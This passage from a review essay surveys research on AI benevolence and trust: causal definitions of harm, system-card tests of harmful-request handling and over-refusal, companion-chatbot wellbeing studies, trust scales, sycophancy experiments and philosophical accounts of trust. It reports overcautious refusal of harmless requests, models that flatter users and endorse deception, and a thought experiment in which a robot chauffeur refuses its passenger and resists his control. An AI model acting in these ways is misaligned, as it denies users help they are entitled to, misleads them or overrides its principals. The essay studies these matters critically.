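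Richens and colleagues also tried their method on the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how far each daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. They defined harm as a patient doing worse than the same patient would have done without the drug. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3. By choosing a somewhat lower dose, a doctor could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the improvement, or halve the harm while losing 0.2 per cent.

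These are large reductions for a small sacrifice, but they were calculated, not measured in a trial of the lower doses. Utility covered only the symptoms in the model, so side effects did not count as harm.

### When something else would have done the damage

The counterfactual account gives odd results when a second threat would have done the same damage. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it.

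In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues keep the notion but define it differently. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility, which is roughly the level they could expect.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

In symbols, u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′), where u is utility, o is the actual outcome, d is the default utility and o′ is the better outcome.

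"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The tester changes the action in the causal model and may hold some other facts as they really were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead from the heart attack. If the tester removes the heart attack but keeps the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. By the same reasoning, Beckers and colleagues conclude that a military drone harms refugees when it bombs their camp shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

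Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by ignoring some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them, the tester compares Alice's theft with no theft and leaves out her effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which routes to ignore gives the tester too much freedom to shape the result.

Richens and colleagues reply that the right comparison depends on the question, and give two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a second thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The thief seems to have harmed Bob, but some philosophers deny that the shooter harmed the captive. A comparison that ignores the prevented threat gives the expected answer for the thief, while one that includes it gives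 the expected answer for the shooter.

They also argue that holding facts fixed can lead a tester to blame the wrong person. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. Yet if the tester holds fixed the fact that the other sniper never fired, a rescue would have worked, and the officer's decision counts as a harm.

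An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how much such choices could matter in a legal dispute. A self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need ten to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less than hitting the vehicle would have.

Beckers and colleagues count Bob's injury as harm, because the car caused it and Bob could expect to arrive unhurt. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, the injury is not what they call strict harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as a third option, the car did strictly harm him. The formula from Richens and colleagues gives no harm if the default is doing nothing, and some harm if the default is alerting Bob. Both definitions show that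 Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car should have had, but neither settles the dispute.

### When someone only fails to help

A definition of harm also has to leave out most failures to do good. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say Batman harmed him.

Both groups of researchers exclude this case by choosing a default. Richens and colleagues take the default action to be giving nothing, unless the person with the clubs is a shop assistant and the customer has already paid. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at what the other person can expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where waiters don't expect tips. Both definitions therefore require somebody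 to decide what people owe one another before calculating any harm.

The two approaches give different answers when one person's failure to help exposes someone to another person's wrongdoing. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve robs him, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. To count Eve's robbery as harm, Beckers and colleagues have to set Bob's default utility above the utility of being robbed. Alice's decision then also counts as harm, because she could have prevented the robbery. Richens and colleagues consider this a mistake, and avoid it by making "Alice keeps her clubs" the default action. Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, but this doesn't separate Alice's decision from Eve's, because both act in the same context.

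The opposite complaint applies to the medical example. Beckers and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a cure when such effective treatments exist, so they set the default utility at that of being cured. They also compare each option with all the others, not only with no treatment. The percentages for no treatment under their definition are calculated from the same assumptions.

| Patients harmed | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
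|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

The 16 per cent are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors normally measure a medicine's harm against a placebo, and would call treatment 1 less effective for these patients, not harmful.

The top row matters most for "do no harm". Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so looks better than one that uses treatment 2. This is correct if the hospital considers only harm, but Richens and colleagues weigh harm against utility, and on their score treatment 2 beats no treatment until λ exceeds 3. Above 3, a system would let 40 patients die to avoid killing 10. The weight of 100 in the aripiprazole calculation is far higher.

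Choosing a different default action would also answer the objection. Richens and colleagues say that if clinical guidelines require treatment 1, that treatment is the natural baseline, so a doctor who gives nothing can be doing harm. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the baseline is doing nothing. But a guideline can also be a poor baseline. Beckers and colleagues point out that if a doctor follows it and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, comparing the treatment with itself shows no harm. Richens and colleagues would compare the treatment with no treatment in that case, because the question is what the drug did, not whether the doctor behaved properly.

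In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues also propose a range of defaults instead of a single level. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper present counts as a harm, a more expensive one as a benefit, and one within that range as neither. This range resembles the neutral point on Singh and Mayer's scale of benevolence.

Adding up harm across many people also leaves out how the harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would object more to the second policy, so Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group.

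Both definitions are precise enough to test a system against once someone supplies the causal model, the utilities and the default. Supplying them is harder for a chatbot than for a drug. Beckers and colleagues accept that their calculations become impractical with many variables, though they expect most useful models to be small. Richens and colleagues note that the Beckers definition cannot be applied even to their aripiprazole model, because it has a continuous range of doses.

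### Testing the answers

AI developers usually test a model's answers, not their consequences. For each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. One test measures how often the model responds acceptably to harmful requests, and another measures how often it refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The two results need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test while failing the second.

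*Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary published on the website LessWrong, gives figures for an older model. Claude Opus 4.5 responded acceptably to 99.78 per cent of harmful requests, a score so high that the commentary calls the test saturated. It refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. At those rates, 10,000 requests of each kind would lead Opus 4.5 to give about 22 unacceptable answers and 23 needless refusals. The harmless requests all concerned potentially sensitive topics, so needless refusals are probably rarer in everyday use.

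Later models show that improving on one test can mean doing worse on the other. Claude Mythos 5.1, whose card appeared in September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did well on both tests, so the trade-off is avoidable.

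Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where it receives additional safety instructions, than when developers used it without those instructions. A score therefore depends on the product in which the model is tested as well as on the model itself.

These tests compare an answer with the developer's policy, not with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent to someone who could have found the recipe in a library. On the simple counterfactual account, the answer may have harmed nobody, even if an attack follows. The test still counts it as a failure, which is closer to how Beckers and colleagues treat pre-empted harm. It also fails a dangerous answer that nobody acts on, so it measures the risk of harm rather than harm itself.

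The test of harmful requests measures non-maleficence, much of it toward people other than the user. If a user asks for a nerve agent, the likely victims are strangers. A high score is good for those strangers, but it is weak evidence that the model or its developer is concerned for the user. The test of needless refusals measures a small part of beneficence, namely whether the model gives help that is safe to give. This is close to what McKnight and colleagues called helpfulness, and it has the same limits.

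### Following the users

Anthropic's tests also cover users' wellbeing, and it lists mental health and child safety among the areas it tested for Claude Opus 4.8. Testers can judge whether a reply to a distressed person is suitable, but researchers have to follow the person over time to find out how months of such replies affect them.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of AI for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the study linked to less interaction with other people. The study counted use as zero for the 108 of the 439 who had stopped using chatbots. The results were consistent when it analysed only the 331 who had continued.

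The study is unusually long, but it cannot directly establish the baseline. Users chose how much time to spend with the characters. A bereavement or a move to a new city could leave someone unhappy, cut them off from friends and lead them to seek company from a chatbot, without the chatbot making anything worse. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also did not return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

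Random assignment addresses self-selection but doesn't settle which baseline to use. In the trial behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers varied the kind of conversation, and emotional support made up 43.1 per cent of conversations among people assigned to personal topics, against 9.6 per cent among those free to talk about anything. This design can show whether personal conversations are better or worse for people than other conversations, but not whether participants would have been better off without a chatbot, because all of them used one.

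The distinction between harming and failing to benefit also appears in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Researchers tested AI that sought a relationship with its users and found that it improved their mood temporarily but did not benefit their wellbeing in the long term. Participants who had emotional conversations with the AI had relatively worse emotional wellbeing, which the researchers thought might reflect "an opportunity cost rather than direct harm". In other words, the conversations may have replaced something better without damaging anyone. The evidence for this is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the groups they compared.

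AI built to improve wellbeing may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, an app that combines a chatbot with activities and weekly insights. When researchers asked participants about using it, 58 per cent mentioned, unprompted, that their overall wellbeing had improved, and 22 per cent credited the chatbot with benefits. These responses rely on users' own estimates of how they would have felt without the app. The researchers say the responses agree with the trial's measurements, but describe their evidence as preliminary.

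Studies of wellbeing come closer than the other tests to the "do good to the trustor" part of the 1995 definition, because they measure what happens to the person who relies on the system. They don't measure the trustee's reasons. Testing for those would require defining intention as well as harm, and researchers have built some definitions of intention from the same kind of causal model.

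## Do people see benevolence in AI systems, and are they right to?

Researchers usually find out whether people see benevolence in a machine by asking them to agree or disagree with statements about it. Many of these statements come from a five-item scale that Mayer and Davis wrote for employees rating their top management, so researchers have to reword it for any other trustee.

A questionnaire written about "top management" is easy to adapt when the new trustee is a person. *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders' interpersonal trust* replaced "top management" with a class monitor, so participants rated statements such as "My needs and wishes are very important to monitor B". Adapting the same questionnaire to a robot with a camera and a microphone took more work in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023). Some items needed only a new subject, while others were "altogether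 irrelevant". The study kept all five benevolence items with slight changes.

A questionnaire item reworded to apply to robots can still puzzle the people who answer it. Someone may disagree strongly that their needs are important to a robot because they think a robot cannot regard anything as important, or because they think it was built to exploit them. The answer is the same in both cases, but only the second reason is a criticism of the robot.

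### Letting people decline the question

Ullman and Malle dealt with this problem in a questionnaire for rating people, robots, AI and animals. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how they developed it. Respondents rate the trustee on single words or short phrases, and can answer "Does Not Fit" to any of them instead of giving a number.

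The first version of Ullman and Malle's trust measure had no benevolence dimension. They had asked people to place 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", between trust that an agent can complete a task and trust that it "will not place you at risk". The ratings fell into four groups, which they called capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

For the second version, Ullman added terms about positive concern, such as "kind", "looks out for others" and "shows goodwill". He asked 92 people to sort 41 terms into two to six unlabelled groups, and most used at least four. When they then named their groups, 21 people chose "caring" for one of them, 20 chose "kind" and 13 chose "benevolent". Benevolence became the fifth dimension, with four of the 20 items. People therefore separated goodwill from honesty and principle once the list had enough words for it, which fits the distinction between doing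 good and avoiding harm.

The added terms are broader than the ABI definition, because "looks out for others" describes general kindness rather than concern for a particular trustor.

Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots routinely receive more "Does Not Fit" answers, especially on the moral items, which now include benevolence, but their account gives no overall rate. They suggest that the performance items may be enough for a self-driving car, while a social robot that talks may need the moral ones too.

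An average rating can mislead when many people decline to give one. Suppose a survey asks 100 people to rate a warehouse robot's kindness from 0 to 7, and 70 of them answer that the word does not fit. If the other 30 give it an average of 5, a report that gave only the average would suggest that people find the robot quite kind, when most of them declined to rate it.

It's less certain that people tell the five dimensions apart when they judge an actual machine. Malle and Ullman found that scores on the different dimensions tend to correlate highly, often above .50, and that the ratings usually fall into only two statistical groups, performance and morality. In support of five separate dimensions, Ullman found that new information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores.

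Other researchers have questioned the evidence behind the scale. The HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) entry scores the published documentation of the second version at 23 per cent, because it met three of 13 guidelines. According to the database, much of the missing information is in Ullman's dissertation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) makes the more basic objection that the developers tested the scale on people who had read sentences about a robot's behaviour, so it may not work as reliably for people who interact with a real robot.

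Lankton and McKnight's earlier work left open whether users judge a product like Facebook by human or technical qualities. In 2015, they and Tripp compared Facebook with Microsoft Access, a database program. Human-like measures such as benevolence worked better for Facebook, which users saw as more human, and technical measures such as helpfulness worked better for Access. This suggests that a benevolence questionnaire suits a chatbot better than a spreadsheet, although a high score wouldn't show that the chatbot is benevolent.

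### An assistant beside a Reddit post

One of the most recent measurements comes from *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 270 Reddit users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that placed an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topics and checked its facts. For about half of the participants, it also briefly explained its output. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four combinations.

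Participants then rated the assistant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on statements adapted from Wang and Benbasat's work on recommendation agents. Three statements measured benevolence. One was "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind", which is close to the 1995 definition. The other two were about whether the assistant cared about helping the participant and whether it paid attention to what they would find useful. A participant could agree that it paid attention merely because the summary was useful, and none of the three statements covers whether the assistant's maker had a motive other than profit.

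The table gives the average ratings and how strongly each was associated with two other judgments. The associations are standardised, and each is adjusted for the other judgment.

| | Average rating | Association with seeming intelligent | Association with seeming person-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | .65 | .02 |
| Integrity | 4.81 | .49 | .07 |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | .36 | .34 |

On average, participants thought the assistant was competent but were close to neutral on whether it was benevolent, with a score near 4. That average may combine different opinions, because the scale had no "does not fit" option for people who thought the question made no sense.

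The main finding about benevolence, in the last column, is that participants who saw the assistant as more person-like also tended to see it as more benevolent, even after Mao and colleagues controlled for its perceived intelligence. With the same control, seeming person-like was not reliably associated with perceived ability or integrity. This makes some sense, because a calculator can be good at its task and follow its rules without being anything like a person, but it is hard to imagine it having someone's interests in mind.

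Part of the association may come from the questionnaire. One of the four statements measuring whether the assistant seemed person-like was "The AI assistant has its own intentions." A participant who rejected that statement could hardly agree that the assistant had their best interests in mind, unless they were thinking of the people who made it. Mao and colleagues found, however, that the two sets of answers were statistically distinguishable, so the statements did not all measure a single belief.

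The association also doesn't show that making an assistant more person-like would make people find it more benevolent. All participants saw the same style of presentation, and they rated everything in one survey straight after seeing the post. Participants who decided that the assistant was on their side might then have come to see it as more like a person. Someone in a good mood, or someone who likes AI in general, might have rated it highly on everything. Mao and colleagues say that they cannot separate these possibilities with their data.

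Mao and colleagues randomised only the number of functions and the explanation, and neither reliably changed perceived benevolence. The explanation seemed to raise it slightly (p = .021), but they tested 12 such effects, so at least one was fairly likely to look this strong by chance, and the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for this. They also cite an experiment by Krämer and colleagues that did vary a social cue and found an effect specific to benevolence, so a causal link between social cues and perceived benevolence is plausible.

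Mao and colleagues prepared the assistant's text in advance, with no model running during the study, and everyone in the same group saw the same words. Participants' ratings of the assistant's benevolence still varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across the whole sample. The experimental conditions explained little of this variation, so most of it must have come from the participants. Some may have needed a summary more than others, but the assistant had not treated any of them with special care.

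Participants in the study had one brief encounter with one post and little chance to test the assistant. In the ABI model, such early impressions are the least informative about benevolence.

### Goodwill by association

People who have used a system for longer may have better reasons for their opinion of it. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Nearly all of them used it at least once a week. The researchers asked them to describe, in their own words, their trust in the app, then sorted the answers using the ABI model.

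Users judged Merlin's ability mainly from experience, and most thought it was right at least nine times in ten. They inferred its integrity from the reputation of the Cornell Lab, although they didn't know how the app worked. They inferred its benevolence from the birdwatching community that they and the developers belonged to. One user said that hardly anyone in the community would try to sabotage the app, because "it doesn't benefit anybody". Another contrasted Merlin with advertisements and said the app had no "malicious intent".

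These users looked for goodwill in the people around the software, much as Singh and Mayer recommend, and did not claim that the image classifier cared about them. Two wanted the app to share their data for science, conservation or improvements to the app. Others were uneasy that voice assistants might be monitoring them, although Merlin may also collect their location.

These users' reasoning is sensible but incomplete. Birdwatchers' good intentions are some evidence of the intentions of developers who are birdwatchers themselves, but weaker evidence of how the lab handles location data, which may depend on its funding or its lawyers. If an advertising company bought Merlin, the community would be just as friendly and the app would look the same, but users would have lost much of their reason to trust the people who control it.

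Kim and colleagues also found that users checked the app's answers despite their good opinion of it. They compared the answers with reference photographs, asked more experienced birdwatchers or looked for the bird themselves. One never recorded a species based on the sound feature alone. When the interviewers asked whether they would use Merlin to help a vet identify a sick bird, several doubted that it could recognise one, since sick birds might be rare in its training data. None of this implied doubt about the developers' motives. Their goodwill, like that of the devoted but clueless mentor, was no reason to expect a correct answer.

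The sample favoured the app, because people who had given up on Merlin did not take part. The interests of users and developers also rarely conflict in birdwatching. Users of a lending or dating app would have less reason to assume that everyone involved wants the same thing.

### When agreement looks like support

Researchers can test whether people trust a system more when it serves them better, without settling whether software can have any regard for its users. Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is a good test case because it can make a user feel supported by a system that would have given almost anyone the same support.

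Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the user had mentioned deception or other harm. In one case, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. In the most popular reply on Reddit, a human explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

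For a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone had described a conflict and the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models they tested said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases. The models also responded to a separate set of statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, and endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position.

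Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which human readers had found the user at fault, followed by a reply that either took the user's side or agreed with the human readers. Participants answered as if they were the user. In another, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had set the model to be either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

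The table shows how far the sycophantic group differed from the other group on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Reading about a conflict | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The published version adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, and reports that a single interaction made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

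One could argue that participants were not wrong to trust the sycophantic model more. Someone who is upset about a quarrel may want comfort, and the sycophantic model provided it. The Reddit community had judged who was in the wrong, not what would be best for the user, and an apology sometimes does more harm than good. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, so some who talked to the sycophantic model may have been in the right.

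But random assignment weakens this defence. Chance decided which model each person received, so on average one group cannot have been much more in the right than the other. The sycophantic model took people's side because the researchers had set it to, and it would have done much the same if those people had behaved worse. Participants could therefore learn very little about their situation from its support, yet they trusted it more. A friend who cared about them might have comforted them too, but would also have wanted to know what they had done. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

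Cheng and colleagues measured overall trust with the second version of Ullman and Malle's scale, which includes benevolence. A higher score could mean that participants thought the model was more benevolent, but it could also mean that they thought it was more competent or more honest. It would be useful to know whether the four benevolence items rose more than the others. The experiments also measured what participants said they would do about the conflict, not what they later did.

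In the reading experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like. The effects of sycophancy held in both styles, so human-sounding language does not explain them. Mao and colleagues found that benevolence is associated with seeming person-like, but a system can apparently gain trust by agreeing with people even when it sounds like a machine.

Developers have a reason not to fix sycophancy, because people return to a model that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues add that companies train models on users' immediate reactions, so users who reward agreement can make the next model more sycophantic. Under the 1995 definition, a company that kept its model agreeable to retain customers would not be showing benevolence, even if those customers felt supported.

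Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how it affected them. So people could come to a lower, more realistic view of a chatbot's benevolence and still be harmed as much by its advice.

That study also shows how easily a questionnaire can mix flattery with care. It measured how responsive the chatbot seemed by asking participants how far it had made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. An average of all six answers would not distinguish a flatterer, who can make someone feel validated and affirmed without understanding them, from a good friend, who may understand them without making them feel either.

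### Does a warm manner help?

People might also take warmth for goodwill. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version on tasks where mistakes could matter, such as answering medical questions. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when users said they were sad.

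The comparison is troubling because sad users are the most likely to want a sign of concern, and the warm models would have given them worse information along with it. Other ways of training for warmth might avoid this problem, so the experiment does not show that every warm system is less accurate. It also measured only the models' errors, not whether people trusted the warm versions more.

People do not always respond well to a chatbot's warmth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how warmth affects people's reliance on a chatbot when they search for information. Only seven of roughly 200 participants mentioned warmth when they explained their decisions. Four of them counted it against the chatbot, and one complained that it was often wrong despite its cheerful manner. Another said they trusted it because of its enthusiasm and the information it used to support its sources. Seven comments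 are too few to show which reaction is more common, and people may not notice when a friendly tone influences them.

*CompanionSim* (2026), a much larger pair of studies, found that people can trust a chatbot less when it behaves like a companion. The first study showed simulated chatbots to 628 people in the United States, and the second to 3,646 people in several countries. Companion-like behavior lowered ratings of likability, humanlikeness, emotional trust and trust in the chatbot's competence, each in at least one of the two studies. Claims about having a relationship with the user consistently lowered all four.

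This result limits what one can conclude from the sycophancy experiments. People evidently do not trust every display of affection, and a chatbot that claims a bond with a stranger may seem as insincere as a salesperson who does the same. The result also fits the association Mao and colleagues found, because the same behaviour lowered trust and made the chatbots seem less human.

Some other findings in *CompanionSim* agree with the sycophancy results. Replies that invalidated the user lowered both kinds of trust, and statements in which the chatbot called itself an AI lowered its likability and trust in its competence. But a chatbot may have to contradict users to help them, and telling them that they are talking to software is honest. A developer who adjusted a chatbot to maximise such ratings would therefore tend to remove some of the behaviour that a user with good judgment would want.

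The same studies found that frequent users of AI gave higher ratings on all four measures, and the difference was largest for the two kinds of trust. These people may have learned from long experience that chatbots usually treat them well. It is just as possible that people who trusted chatbots from the start used them more, while those who felt badly treated stopped.

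## Can an AI system wish anyone well, and does trust require it?

Some philosophers would say that everyone who trusted a chatbot in these studies made a mistake, however well it served them. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Trust, unlike reliance, depends on the trustee having goodwill or a similar motive.
- AI systems have no goodwill or similar motive.
- People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.

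The word "properly" matters because people can trust a swindler. Philosophers who accept the argument can agree that many users feel trust towards a chatbot, but they hold that these users are wrong about what kind of thing it is.

### Ryan's case against trusting AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends this conclusion against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which wanted people to be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan accepts that people can trust the organisations but denies that they can trust the technology.

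Ryan divides trust into five components. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes that the trustee is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what the trustee does. The trustor may also feel betrayed if the trustee fails, and expects the trustee to act from a certain kind of motive. A self-driving car can meet the first three conditions, since its passengers may be confident that it will reach the station, think it drives well, and risk injury if it drives badly. Ryan argues that no AI system meets the last two.

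Ryan illustrates his view of betrayal with Herman Tavani's thought experiment about a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to rush his wife to hospital and tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses because its job is to protect its passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no choice. Ryan concludes that people can only be disappointed in AI, not betrayed by it. The example supports this less than he suggests, because a human chauffeur who refused for the same reason would not obviously have betrayed Tavani either.

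Philosophers disagree about which motive trust requires, so Ryan tests AI against three accounts.

| Account of trust | What the trustor counts on | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A prediction that the trustee will perform, whatever the motive | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | The trustee's goodwill towards the trustor | AI fails because it cannot feel anything for anyone |
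| Normative | The trustee's commitment to doing what it ought to do | AI fails because it cannot bear responsibility |

Ryan dismisses the rational account with an example from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but if they know his reason, they do not trust him. The rational account would count their prediction as trust, so Ryan thinks it describes something other than trust.

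The affective account requires more of the trustee, who must have the trustor's interests at heart, act out of goodwill, and be glad to respond to the trust. Ryan accepts that engineers may give a machine motivational states and make it imitate emotional reactions. But he argues that a machine cannot consciously feel satisfaction or suffering, so nothing that happens to the trustor matters to it.

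On the normative account, the trustee must understand what the trustor expects and be free to decide whether it is right. For example, a trustworthy person whose friend expects him to keep a secret would still call the police if the secret was a kidnapped politician in the friend's basement. The trustee must also be someone others can reasonably blame. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to bear responsibility for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. He thinks calling AI "trustworthy" encourages that excuse, and he would say "reliable AI" instead.

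Ryan also rules out trust based on moral commitment, so his argument does not depend on goodwill alone. He limits it to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks such as predicting disease, and sets general AI aside as speculative. His description of AI as producing pre-defined responses fits a tumour detector better than a current language model, which can discuss a user's divorce and then write a computer program. His point about feeling still applies to both if neither feels anything.

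### Does trust need goodwill?

Baier's case for the first premise rested on the difference between betrayal and disappointment. Karen Jones, whose 1996 paper Ryan also draws on, describes trust as an optimistic attitude to another person's goodwill and competence. If you trust someone, you expect them to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on them". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this optimism limits the conclusions people draw about each other. When a friend is late for dinner, someone who trusts her assumes that the train was slow, while someone who distrusts her may decide that she doesn't care about their feelings.

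Goodwill need not be the trustee's only motive, though Ryan says it should be a predominant one. He wants his partner to stay faithful because she knows an affair would hurt him, not because she worries about finding somewhere else to live, a worry that would disappear if she inherited a flat.

But even without goodwill, she might stay faithful after the inheritance because she had promised to. Ryan counts Onora O'Neill among the philosophers who base trust on a normative commitment instead of goodwill. Ordinary cases support them. A doctor may find a patient tiresome and still treat him conscientiously, and the patient can trust her while knowing that she dislikes him. Governments that sign a peace treaty after a war may have no goodwill toward each other. O'Neill also observes that people can trust someone with a mediocre record, so for her, trust isn't just a prediction from past performance.

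On this view, a machine would need to recognise an obligation and treat it as a reason to act, as the doctor does, but it would not need to like anyone. Ryan's objection about responsibility would still apply, because patients could not hold the machine to account as they can the doctor, and it could not accept the blame.

InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes Russell Hardin's description of "trust as encapsulated interest" from a 2002 book. In his view, one person trusts another because the other values their relationship and so has a selfish reason to take the first person's interests into account. This requires neither affection nor duty. A plumber might repair a boiler properly because he hopes the customer will call him again. If that were his only motive, it would not be benevolence under the 1995 definition, but for Hardin it is one of the most common reasons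 to think someone trustworthy.

To fit Hardin's account, a machine would need its own stake in continuing to deal with the user. There is little reason to think a chatbot loses anything when a user leaves. Its developer does, so the account fits the company more easily than the software. But the company's interest protects users only if bad service drives them away, and in the sycophancy experiments, flattery made people more willing to return.

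Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitments rather than motives, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. In one of her examples, a man brings too many sandwiches to work every day, and a colleague comes to count on the spare ones. If he brings none one day, the colleague may be disappointed but has no right to feel betrayed, because he never committed to providing lunch. If he had promised lunch, the colleague could trust him to bring it, whatever his reason for promising. For Hawley, a trustworthy person avoids making commitments they can't keep and keeps the ones they make.

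A machine can print "I will remind you at nine", but it is unclear whether that commits the machine, its developer or nobody. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* credits Hawley with the view that people really expect reliability, not trustworthiness, from non-human things. If that attribution is right, she rejects the goodwill part of Ryan's first premise but reaches much the same conclusion about machines.

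### Trustworthiness from function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, consider whether Hawley's account could cover machines. A system for diagnosing cancer might be "committed" to whatever its designers intended it to do. But if their plan left it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours, it would keep all its commitments by missing them. On this account, a self-driving car that rejected every destination would also be perfectly trustworthy, because it would never break a commitment.

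Simion and Kelp also reject goodwill as a condition. People can sensibly ask whether a factory robot is trustworthy, and the answer may be yes or no, even though the robot has no will or character. They quote Simon Blackburn's remark that people often trust others while knowing little about their psychology, supposing only that they have "traits sufficient to get the job done".

In place of goodwill, they propose that a trustee is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet its obligations. A machine gets its obligations from its functions, which can have two sources:

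- A design function comes from what the designer intended. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker meant it to cut.
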